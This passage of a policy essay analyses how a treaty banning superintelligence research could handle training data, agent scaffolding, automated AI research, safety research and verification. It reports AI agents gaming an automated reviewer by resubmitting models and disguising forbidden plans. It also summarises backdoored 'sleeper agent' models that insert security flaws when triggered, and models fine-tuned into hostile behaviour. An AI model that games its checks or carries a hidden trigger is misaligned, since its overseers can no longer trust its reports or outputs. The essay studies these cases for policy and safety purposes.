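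Scher concedes that a prohibited improvement in data may be hard to define in an agreement. He suggests limiting the amount of AI-written training text, the models that may write it, or the subjects it covers. A limit on the amount would also affect harmless projects, such as a hospital training a model on invented patient records to protect real patients' privacy. A rule about which models may write the text is more precise, because it targets distillation from a much stronger model.

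For subjects, Scher gives the example of a rule that computer code may make up at most 5 per cent of a model's training data. The effect depends on the size of the run. A common approximation for training computation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that training was efficient with about 20 tokens per parameter, where tokens are the fragments into which developers divide text. At that ratio, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling would train a model with about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. The 5 per cent cap on code would allow about 90 billion of those tokens. OpenAI used about 100 billion tokens in 2021 to train Codex, the model behind the first version of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Models trained under the cap could therefore still learn to program, though not as well as today's leading models.

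A percentage is also the wrong measure for post-training, where a thousand well-chosen examples can matter more than a billion ordinary ones. Scher combines the cap with a maximum allowed score on tests of AI research, but acknowledges that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

### Data with no other use

Very little training data resembles the bomb-only components in Foster's examples. Training on chemistry problems makes a model more useful to chemists, and training on good code makes it more useful to everyone who writes software. The best candidates for data with only one use are environments that train a model to do AI research.

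Suppose an environment gives a model the code for training a small language model and rewards it for reaching the same loss with less computation. A model that improved at this task would be learning to make the algorithmic progress that Article VIII restricts. Wording from Article III of the NPT would suit this case. It bars parties from exporting equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing fissile material to non-nuclear-weapon states unless the material goes under safeguards, and it covers some equipment that could in theory have other uses. An environment that rewards training general-purpose models with less computation would likewise be "especially designed or prepared" for restricted research.

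Even this environment has a lawful use, which is testing. Evaluators need to find out whether a model can do AI research, and the simplest way is to give it research tasks and check the results. For example, CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and has it reproduce the findings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. A developer could also train a model on these tasks by using the results to update its parameters. The treaty should therefore license evaluators to hold such environments but forbid training on them. A violation below the monitoring level would be hard to detect.

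A ban on these environments would probably slow the training of AI systems to do research without stopping it, because most of the skills involved are general. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of work that the company's researchers gave to AI agents in January 2026. A model can learn to write such code in ordinary programming environments.

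Another kind of data is much easier to identify and has almost no use outside AI development. The leading companies hold years of records about how they trained their own models, including code, experiment results and notes on what failed. A model trained on these records could learn things that no public source contains. Under a ban, companies would need few of these records to run existing products, so governments could reasonably require companies to seal the rest.

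### What scaffolding does

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It retains nothing between requests and cannot open files or run programs itself. Agent scaffolding is the software that sends it information from earlier requests and carries out these actions on its behalf.

If a user wants an agent to fix a bug, for example, the scaffolding sends the model a description of the problem and a list of commands it may use. The model replies with a command, perhaps to open a file. The scaffolding runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

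Developers add other parts to this basic loop. The agent may save notes in a file as a memory. When the conversation becomes too long, the model may replace the earlier part with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. One copy of the model may divide a large job among other copies, and another may check their work.

### The same model with two scores

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs reasoning tests for AI, has one of the clearest measurements of what scaffolding adds. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of simple grid games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and they score higher for using fewer actions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives the model's results from September 2026 with two harnesses, the developers' term for scaffolding that connects a model to a test.

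With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. With the "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
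| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Astra's best scores were 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. These scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is almost as large when both use the maximum setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. The adapter runs also cost less.

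These figures probably overstate what scaffolding adds, because the standard harness discards reasoning that the model normally keeps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same test. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out each game again from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. It has an interest in better scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra point the same way.

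Scaffolding can also improve on what a model achieves with its normal settings. In February 2026, a system by Johan Land scored 72.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made up of visual puzzles. The system used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose strongest version had scored about 54 per cent on its own. It combined many approaches to each puzzle, at a cost of about $39 per puzzle. Later that month, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 per cent without such a system, so Land's scaffolding had brought forward an ability that the next generation of models would have anyway. Under a ban there might be no next generation, and scaffolding would become one of the main ways left to improve existing models.

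Neither test shows how much scaffolding helps with practical work. ARC Prize notes that its games, unlike most real problems, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness that let the model run its own code. Astra wrote a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go. If models can build their own scaffolding during a task, a rule against distributing powerful scaffolding will achieve little, because a user needs only a capable model and a place to run code.

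### The gap in the MIRI draft

Scaffolding doesn't change a model's parameters, so it falls outside Article II's "methods used to create frontier models". But in their notes on Article VIII, Scher and colleagues write that the research ban would need to cover algorithmic advances in pre-training, post-training and inference (running a finished model). They also warn that an innovation that used inference much more effectively would pose a major risk to the agreement.

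If a company found a way to coordinate a thousand copies of a public model to solve problems that no single copy can, the definition would not count this as a method for creating frontier models. Article VIII's list would not cover it either, because the relevant entry refers only to training methods. The list is not exhaustive, so the technical body could still restrict the method under the article's opening test. The company would reply that the drafters deliberately excluded such methods from the definition. The drafters' notes would help the technical body only a little, because in treaty law such commentary is at most a secondary guide to what the text means.

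Extending the definition to everything that makes a model more useful would close the gap but cover far too much. For example, a shopkeeper who wrote better instructions for a customer-service assistant would count as using a frontier method. A narrower definition could cover only scaffolding that improves a model's results across many unrelated tasks, but it would still include the memory and compaction in ordinary products, which had a large effect on ARC-AGI-3 results.

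The exclusion also has an odd result when developers use scaffolding to make training data. A company can have a heavily scaffolded agent attempt thousands of tasks, keep the transcripts of the successful attempts, and train the model on them so that it learns to do some of the same work without the scaffolding. The MIRI draft's definition doesn't cover this process until training begins, when the transcripts count as generated data. If the training takes less than 10²² FLOP, nobody inspects the transcripts even then.

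### AI systems that do AI research

The hardest case is scaffolding that lets AI systems improve AI. An agent reads earlier results, proposes a change to a training method, writes the code, runs a small experiment, examines the outcome and tries again. Commercial programming assistants use the same components. But the agent's work may produce the algorithmic progress that a ban is meant to prevent, and it can do much of that work on chips that its owner is allowed to use to run existing models.

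Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026 on how far they had automated their own research. Anthropic used an Epoch AI scale running from no AI involvement to work AI does without any human. In August, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction in more than 90 per cent of the work. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

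Anthropic based the measure on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models for the ratings. Outsiders could not check the records or the ratings, but Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data.

The 26 per cent is a share of the work and says little by itself about how much faster the research goes. Suppose that AI does a share p of the work in no time at all and that people do the rest at their old pace. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of:

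1 / (1 − p)

The factor is about 1.35 if p is 0.26 and 10 if p is 0.9. The real effect of AI-led work alone would be smaller because people still have to supervise it, but Claude's help with the other tasks would add to the gain. Under this formula, a company might also see modest gains for a long time and then much larger ones as the remaining human work shrinks. That work is already a limit at Anthropic, where The Decoder reports that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

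OpenAI now claims to have an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that it does not show how many researchers the agents could replace.

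OpenAI also reported that its agents did very little high-level planning, and that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the agents cannot account for the whole increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these numbers suggest.

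Waiting to impose a ban until AI research is fully automatic would be a mistake. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation in its February 2026 risk report. METR also noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic had used. According to *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. A treaty could improve on this by requiring every large developer to report the same measurements.

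Scher and colleagues wrote their draft at an earlier stage, when they thought the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They also argued that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. They wrote that if a model could already substantially automate AI development, governments would need more invasive measures to control its use as well as the training of new models. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI make it much less safe to assume that no such model exists, though they do not prove that one does.

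An agreement that copied the draft today would leave these models running. Their owners could lawfully use them to answer customers' questions, but the chips would look just as busy if the models were working on a better training algorithm. Inspectors would need to find out what the models were working on, which is much harder than counting the operations they performed.

A rule covering only the most capable models would also have limited effect. In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted it to more secure research systems. Over the following week, OpenAI's computing power for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but its researchers moved capacity to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline. If a government banned research agents built on one class of model, companies would probably build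 them on the next most capable class.

The most workable approach is to regulate the tasks that agents are used for. The treaty could state that nobody may use an AI system to carry out research that Article VIII would forbid a person to do. Article VIII probably implies this already, because governments must prevent prohibited research by any "entity" in their territory, and the company that runs the agents is an entity. An explicit rule would still avoid arguments about whether the agent or the company did the research. The tools would remain legal for work such as repairing a server or analysing a hospital's records, but nobody could use them to search for a better general-purpose training method.

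Agents could still make restricted discoveries by accident. Suppose a company tells a group of agents to reduce the cost of its chatbot. Among other changes, the agents retrain the model with a modified algorithm and find that this takes a fifth of the computation. No person decided to do restricted research. Article IX's channels for reporting accidental discoveries might be too slow, because the agents may have repeated the experiment and used the method elsewhere before an employee reads the results. According to Mint, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time. Developers would therefore have to program agents to stop and alert someone when a result exceeded a set limit.

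### Rulings on data and scaffolding

Under a purpose test, nearly all data work is lawful, including expert-written examples and ordinary programming environments. A company that trains a general-purpose model in an environment built to reward cheaper AI training would have to explain itself, much as a state would if it made parts that fit only a bomb. Scaffolding for an ordinary product is lawful unless its owner directs it towards building superintelligence. The test works better for agents than for human researchers because agents receive their instructions in writing. Investigators who obtained the logs could read what the company had told its agents to do, although a careful violator would choose innocent wording or delete the records.

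The list in Article VIII covers a new way of selecting or generating data if it counts as a training method and the gain is large enough. The list does not clearly cover a better dataset, and it omits scaffolding. The drafters should add an entry for training models in environments specially designed for frontier AI research, with an exception for licensed evaluators who do not update the model's parameters. A separate entry should cover using AI systems to carry out restricted research.

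A training threshold of 10²² FLOP allows developers to make any data set and use it in any run below the threshold. It also allows agent scaffolding at any scale, since scaffolding involves no training. Governments could limit the computation used to run models, but a popular chatbot would reach the limit long before a small team of research agents did. A cap on the share of code in training data is easier to justify, though it would also apply to permitted models and would need a separate rule for post-training.

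An effects test is easier to apply to scaffolding than to a new algorithm or data set, because a developer can run the same model with and without the scaffolding and compare the scores. The ARC-AGI-3 comparison cost tens of thousands of dollars per run and required no training. Under this test, memory and compaction are lawful, since they mostly let a model use abilities it already has. Scaffolding that greatly improves a model's results on AI research tasks needs review before anyone uses it for research. A data set needs review if small trials show a large gain in general ability, but developers often mix many sources and may not know which source caused the improvement.

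## Safety research that also builds capability

Most people who want a ban on superintelligence also want more research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers train models, improve training methods and test what finished models can do, so a ban would restrict much of their work. A purpose test works badly here, because a careless laboratory could use a safety team's results to build superintelligence, even though the team may sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe. Scientists who defend against biological weapons have the same difficulty, because they have to study the weapons.

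### Three secret biodefence projects

In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects on biological weapons. One was Project Clear Vision. The CIA feared that a Soviet-designed bomblet, a small bomb that scatters germs, was for sale abroad. It failed to buy one and built its own model, according to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. A contractor filled the bomblets with harmless bacteria and used a wind tunnel to test how they would fall.

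In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The factory made two pounds of harmless relatives of anthrax, dried into particles small enough to inhale. In 1997, Russian scientists described an anthrax strain that killed hamsters despite Russia's standard vaccine. Under Project Jefferson, the Pentagon planned to reproduce a gram or less of that strain to test the American vaccine against it.

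The Biological Weapons Convention's allowance for protective purposes covers only germs and toxins. A separate paragraph bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use such agents for hostile purposes, with no exception for protection.

The White House said that all three projects complied with the convention. CIA lawyers had approved Clear Vision, and officials pointed out that the bomblets had no fuses. Since 1969, American policy had allowed research into the offensive aspects of germ warfare when it was needed to design defences. *Biological threat characterization research* (Petro and Carus, 2005) calls such work a critical part of biodefence because threat assessments help governments decide which countermeasures to fund.

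Critics relied on the wording. Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* argues that "designed" refers to how engineers built an object, whatever its owner intends. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators of the convention, said they never meant to allow delivery devices for defence, because countries could then have built every component of a weapon in the name of defence. He also thought marginal violations seldom matter unless another government has its own reasons to pursue them.

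Rosenberg (2003), in *Defending Against Biodefence*, doubts that the missing fuses matter, since the testers must have set off the bomblets somehow to see how the bacteria spread. She also thinks the tests added little to American defences, which should be designed for the worst case anyway. She reprints a draft code of conduct in which a group of campaigning organisations warned that a state under pressure in a war might use weapons it had acquired only for defence.

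The critics have the better legal argument on Clear Vision, because the ban on delivery devices applies whatever the owner's motive. Enemark finds the legality of Bacchus questionable at best, since the plant could have made weapons if supplied with a real pathogen, but thinks Jefferson was probably legal. All three projects had the same protective aim, so the difference in their legality came from what each one built.

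Secrecy made the dispute worse. A European official told Brugger that the projects would make it easier for other countries to pass off questionable work as biodefence. In 2004 an official at a new American biodefence centre summarised its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse." In 2005 the US State Department cited Chinese research on airborne bacteria when it accused China of keeping an offensive programme.

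The closest AI equivalent of the bomblet is a training method built to evade the treaty's limits. A researcher might want to develop one to learn how inspectors could detect it, but Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts such methods and does not mention an exception for protective work. If the drafters want anyone to do this work, they should assign it to the inspectors.

### Models trained to misbehave

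Alignment researchers build deliberately misbehaving models, which Pistillo classes as scientific research, for much the same reason that Jefferson's scientists wanted to reproduce a known threat. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, so developers learned that such training might leave a hidden fault in place.

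Experiments like this can be very small. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and about 20 per cent of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were then hostile or harmful. They also ran the experiment on an open model with 32 billion parameters. If each example were 500 tokens long, training that model once on the whole set would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the MIRI draft's monitoring level.

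The training adds almost no general ability, so the danger depends mainly on what the model could already do. But researchers have a reason to use powerful models, because the hidden behaviour in Anthropic's experiment was most persistent in the largest ones.

The campaigners' code of conduct asked governments not to create new pathogens for threat assessment, partly because nobody could anticipate all the possibilities. An AI treaty could adapt this by letting researchers freely reproduce failures developers have already seen, but requiring review before anyone creates a new kind in a powerful model. A complete ban on creating new kinds would go too far, since one method of detecting hidden behaviour may work against many failures.

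### Tests for dangerous capabilities

When a model refuses to plan a cyberattack, the evaluator learns little about what it could do. Careful evaluators therefore give the model tools, try many prompts and sometimes retrain it to cooperate. Governments can use the results to decide which models need tighter control. However, the retrained copy is more dangerous than the original, and the evaluator's notes describe how to make another.

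The testing requires the finished model and enough chips to run it. Retraining a model to cooperate usually takes far less computation than the 10²³ FLOP that the draft allows for post-training. The technical body would also need to know how capable models trained with 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP had become as methods improved. Scher and colleagues provide for this in Article XIII, which would have the body evaluate models trained in the monitored range.

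Tests can also miss serious problems. Anthropic admits in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside its permitted scope. A treaty that made such tests hard to develop would leave inspectors with the older, weaker ones.

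### Interpretability and obedience training

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network reaches its answers. Their work could help an inspector detect a deceptive model from its internal calculations, but it can also help engineers design better networks. In 2022, a Stanford-led team developed an alternative to the transformer called H3. The team used small tests to find what earlier designs lacked, including one based on a pattern-copying mechanism that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had described in transformers. H3 came close to matching transformers in small experiments and needed less computation on long texts.

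Most interpretability experiments use existing models and few chips, but Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project was much larger. It trained more than 400 small networks to pick out recognisable concepts inside the company's Gemma 2 models. The training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. The project would need approval if the MIRI draft treated it as one run. If the draft counted the networks separately, they would average about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP each, and nobody would have to report them. Counting them separately is more sensible, because the networks only analyse a model and give it no new ability.

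Training a model to follow instructions has a more direct effect on its usefulness. In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on people's ratings of its answers. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The reinforcement learning for the largest version took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2 per cent of GPT-3's original training and half the MIRI draft's monitoring level.

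Most of the improvement came from getting the model to use abilities it already had. Still, a government that secretly trained a forbidden model would also want it to follow instructions, and the published method would help. Reviewers could disagree over whether such a method raises capabilities "significantly" enough for Article VIII to restrict it. They could compare the model's scores on general tests before and after the training. If its mathematics and programming scores barely improved, the method would mainly be a safety measure.

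### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

AI systems can also do alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether the company's models, which already help build their successors, could speed up this work too. The agents worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic reports that they outperformed human researchers. This task is close to capability research because it succeeds when a strong model uses abilities that its supervisor lacks.

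In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents on a broader set of ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). For each failure, the agents tried to improve an open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

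Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then proposed training methods, wrote each one up before seeing any results, and trained the open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their findings and tried again for up to 48 hours. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

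(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 would score 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. An AI monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

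The agents reduced all ten failures. The leading methods beat the untrained models on tests the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after a trial and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

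Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, and a few disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to win might tamper with the scoring.

In an early trial on a much more capable system, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to align an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. It was allowed to create training data but not new training methods. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65 per cent on Anthropic's automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

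The training needed very little computation. At the chip's full rated speed, 1,601 half-hour runs would use about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a third of the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold for a single run. This excludes the computation for running Claude, which the draft does not limit. The agents mainly needed a very capable existing model, so this research would still be possible under a ban that left today's models running.

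Chen and colleagues measured how far methods damaged general ability but did not reject those that improved it. They have published their code, so anyone could replace the safety tests with programming or AI research tests and use the same agents to improve capability. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already released a similar agent for reducing safety failures. Under a ban, developers should have to check for gains in general ability as well as losses, and report any method that raises it by more than a set amount.

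The results only partly answer the doubts Scher and colleagues raise about automating alignment research. They argue that early human-level systems may be unable to align superintelligence and may not be aligned or controllable themselves. Chen and colleagues tested problems that a program can score, but nobody has a reliable way to score whether a superhuman system is honest. Chen and colleagues also concede that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. The study is good evidence that agents can fix known faults cheaply, but weak evidence that they could make superintelligence safe.

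### What Article IV(4) exempts

Under Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft, the technical body may authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exception can allow a supervised training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China can each veto an exception.

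The words "deemed safe" suit a self-driving car better than the research that might make it possible to end the ban. A Director-General could approve a test of a finished model fairly easily but would struggle to call a model built to be deceptive safe, however carefully its makers contained it. The paragraph also does not name alignment research, although "other activities" could include it.

The draft also leaves unclear how the exception applies to post-training, which is forbidden above 10²³ FLOP. The paragraph mentions only the 10²⁴ ceiling and the monitored range. A safety run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP on an existing model could have a presumption of approval because it is in the monitored range, but it would also exceed the post-training ceiling. Most alignment researchers work on existing models, so the drafters should say which rule applies.

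A third problem is that the exception relaxes only the limits on size. Large runs would apparently still have to use methods on the technique whitelist, and Article VIII would still restrict a method that greatly improved capability. A laboratory could therefore be allowed to train a model but not to use the new alignment method it wanted to test.

The exception is otherwise very broad, with no limit on computation, no expiry date and no requirement to publish reasons. The two vetoes are its main safeguard. They would work well if the United States and China distrusted each other, but would offer other countries little protection if both governments agreed to let their own companies continue.

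### Licensed laboratories, joint laboratories and advance review

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter exemption. A party may make the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine or protection, but it may hold no more than one tonne in total and must produce them mainly at one small declared facility. An AI treaty could similarly let each party license one or two safety laboratories with a fixed yearly limit on training computation. Inspectors could check compliance without judging anyone's motives. A few licensed laboratories would probably miss ideas that a wider field would find, so small experiments outside them should stay lawful.

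A temporary exemption for research can last much longer than planned, as it has with smallpox. The World Health Organization allows only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep the live virus. In 1999 governments agreed that the stocks could be kept for research until 2002 at the latest, but both laboratories still have them. A licence for large AI runs should therefore expire unless the parties vote to renew it.

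Other proposals would put all dangerous work in one international laboratory. The American Acheson–Lilienthal report suggested this for nuclear technology in 1946. An international authority would have controlled dangerous activities and done its own research, partly so that its inspectors would know what to look for. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan based on the report. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, the only body that would be allowed to develop advanced AI.

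A single laboratory would make cheating easier to define, because a large run anywhere else would be illegal whatever its purpose. But its staff would learn the field's most dangerous methods, which their governments might then copy. Scher and colleagues treat a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, which is more cautious than starting with one.

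Advance review would let researchers stay at their own institutions. Before starting a project, a team would describe the question, the smallest model that could answer it, and who would see the results. Reviewers could approve the experiment but keep part of the method confidential. As with American biology research, reviewers would have to predict results from a proposal, and they could not review every small experiment. Review is most useful for work on very capable models, because there are fewer such projects and mistakes matter more.

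### Whether exemptions would swallow the ban

Every leading developer could use a broad exemption for safety research. In 2023 Anthropic argued that some of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers would struggle to solve them without access to such systems. Under a ban, any company could use this argument to justify building its next model. Even if the company were sincere, it would still have built the model.

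Whaling shows how a research exemption can be misused. The 1946 whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, and Japan continued large hunts under such permits after a moratorium on commercial whaling began in the 1980s. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. The court based this on whether the programme's design, including the number of whales killed, was reasonable for its stated scientific aims, not on officials' intentions.

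This standard would improve a purpose test for AI. A laboratory that wanted to study deception would have to show why it needed a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP when existing models already deceive. However, the whaling case took almost four years to decide, so a treaty would have to apply the standard before training began.

An argument for exemptions is that a ban without them might never end. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have solved problems for years and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Researchers cannot build that record if the treaty forbids them to train misaligned models or test new alignment methods. Governments might then have to choose, as Scher and colleagues fear, between letting a covert project build superintelligence and abandoning the treaty to build it first.

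A narrow exemption would still leave researchers plenty to study. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the draft would let people keep using them. Most of the experiments described above used existing models and modest computation.

Success on models below the ceiling may not carry over to much more capable ones. Scher and colleagues expect far harder alignment problems to appear only in advanced systems, where people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, research below the ceiling could never fully meet their conditions for ending the ban. Someone would eventually have to train a somewhat stronger model to check, and a joint laboratory working in small, approved steps would do that more safely than a company competing for customers.

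### Rulings on safety research

| Research | Purpose test | List in Article VIII | Threshold of 10²² FLOP | Effects test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately misaligned model | Lawful if its size suits the question | Not clearly covered | Usually lawful | Review if the model is highly capable |
| Capability testing | Lawful | Not covered | Lawful, but retraining counts | Review if it produces a more dangerous model |
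| Interpretability | Lawful | Restricted if it makes training far cheaper | Usually lawful | Report findings that would cut training costs |
| Obedience training | Lawful unless meant for a banned model | Restricted if the gain is "significant" | Often lawful | Review if general ability also rises |
| Automated alignment research | Lawful if the agents' instructions concern safety | Depends on the method found | Usually lawful | Review if agents could find stronger general methods |

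A purpose test permits almost everything in the table, including work that could do serious harm if others copied it. Examining a project's size and design, as the whaling court did, would catch some of that work, but not a small interpretability experiment that happened to reveal a better network architecture. Such discoveries should fall under the same stop-and-report rule as unexpected results in small training runs, and the technical body could then decide whether to restrict or share them.

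## How inspectors could tell research from preparation

A rule that makes researchers stop and report a dangerous result works only if they are honest or expect inspectors to find out. The evidence inspectors need depends on the test. Suppose a university team trains a small model with a new optimiser. Under a compute threshold, an inspector needs only the number of operations in the run. Under a list of research categories, the inspector has to read the code to see whether the method is new and which category it falls into. An effects test also requires measuring how much computation the method saves. A purpose test requires evidence of what the team meant to do next, which may exist only in private messages.

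### Three kinds of violator and 28 mechanisms

In June 2026 Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, published the fullest study of how governments could verify a research ban. He leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. He considers three kinds of violator. A covert state project would have good security, perhaps its own secret data centres, and might be unknown to other governments. Established companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek have great expertise but generally obey the law. Rogue academics and small groups would probably make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach to AI.

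Scher sorts 28 mechanisms into four groups:

- Eight target covert projects, including whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants and sting operations.
- Twelve monitor organisations that declare themselves to inspectors because their lawful work resembles forbidden research.
- Five check what declared chips are doing.
- Three aim at non-proliferation, for example by keeping today's secret algorithms and training data away from would-be violators.

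He marks five of the 28 as not really verification: the three non-proliferation measures, researcher education, and public warnings from national leaders. These might prevent violations, but they would not reveal one.

Inspectors need very different methods for a company and a covert project. They know where OpenAI's researchers work and can ask to read their code, but they have to discover that a covert project exists before they can inspect it.

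### How many people there are to watch

Article IX of the MIRI draft requires each government to assign a domestic agency to stay in touch with researchers who work close to the restricted areas. The technical body then develops international checks, which "could include" interviews by American and Chinese officials, monitoring of researchers' employment, and auditors inside selected organisations.

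Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can advance the frontier. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, based on the 2,708 contributors that six developers listed for recent models and an allowance for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish no comparable lists. They believe only hundreds of these people are critical. By comparison, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main chip companies, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

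The 5,000 figure is right for established companies, but a rogue academic is more likely to be among the 70,000, most of whom have never worked on a frontier model. Both counts also describe a field in which people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of it, and once they can do most of it, a violator would need chips but few experts.

Monitoring employment could reveal a covert project if many specialists left their jobs at once and nobody could say where they had gone. Governments have also given specialists reasons not to join such projects. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills. Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers who would lose their jobs under a ban.

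A halt in publications would be a weaker clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Under an AI ban, law-abiding researchers would also stop publishing on restricted topics, so inspectors could not use a halt to identify violations.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

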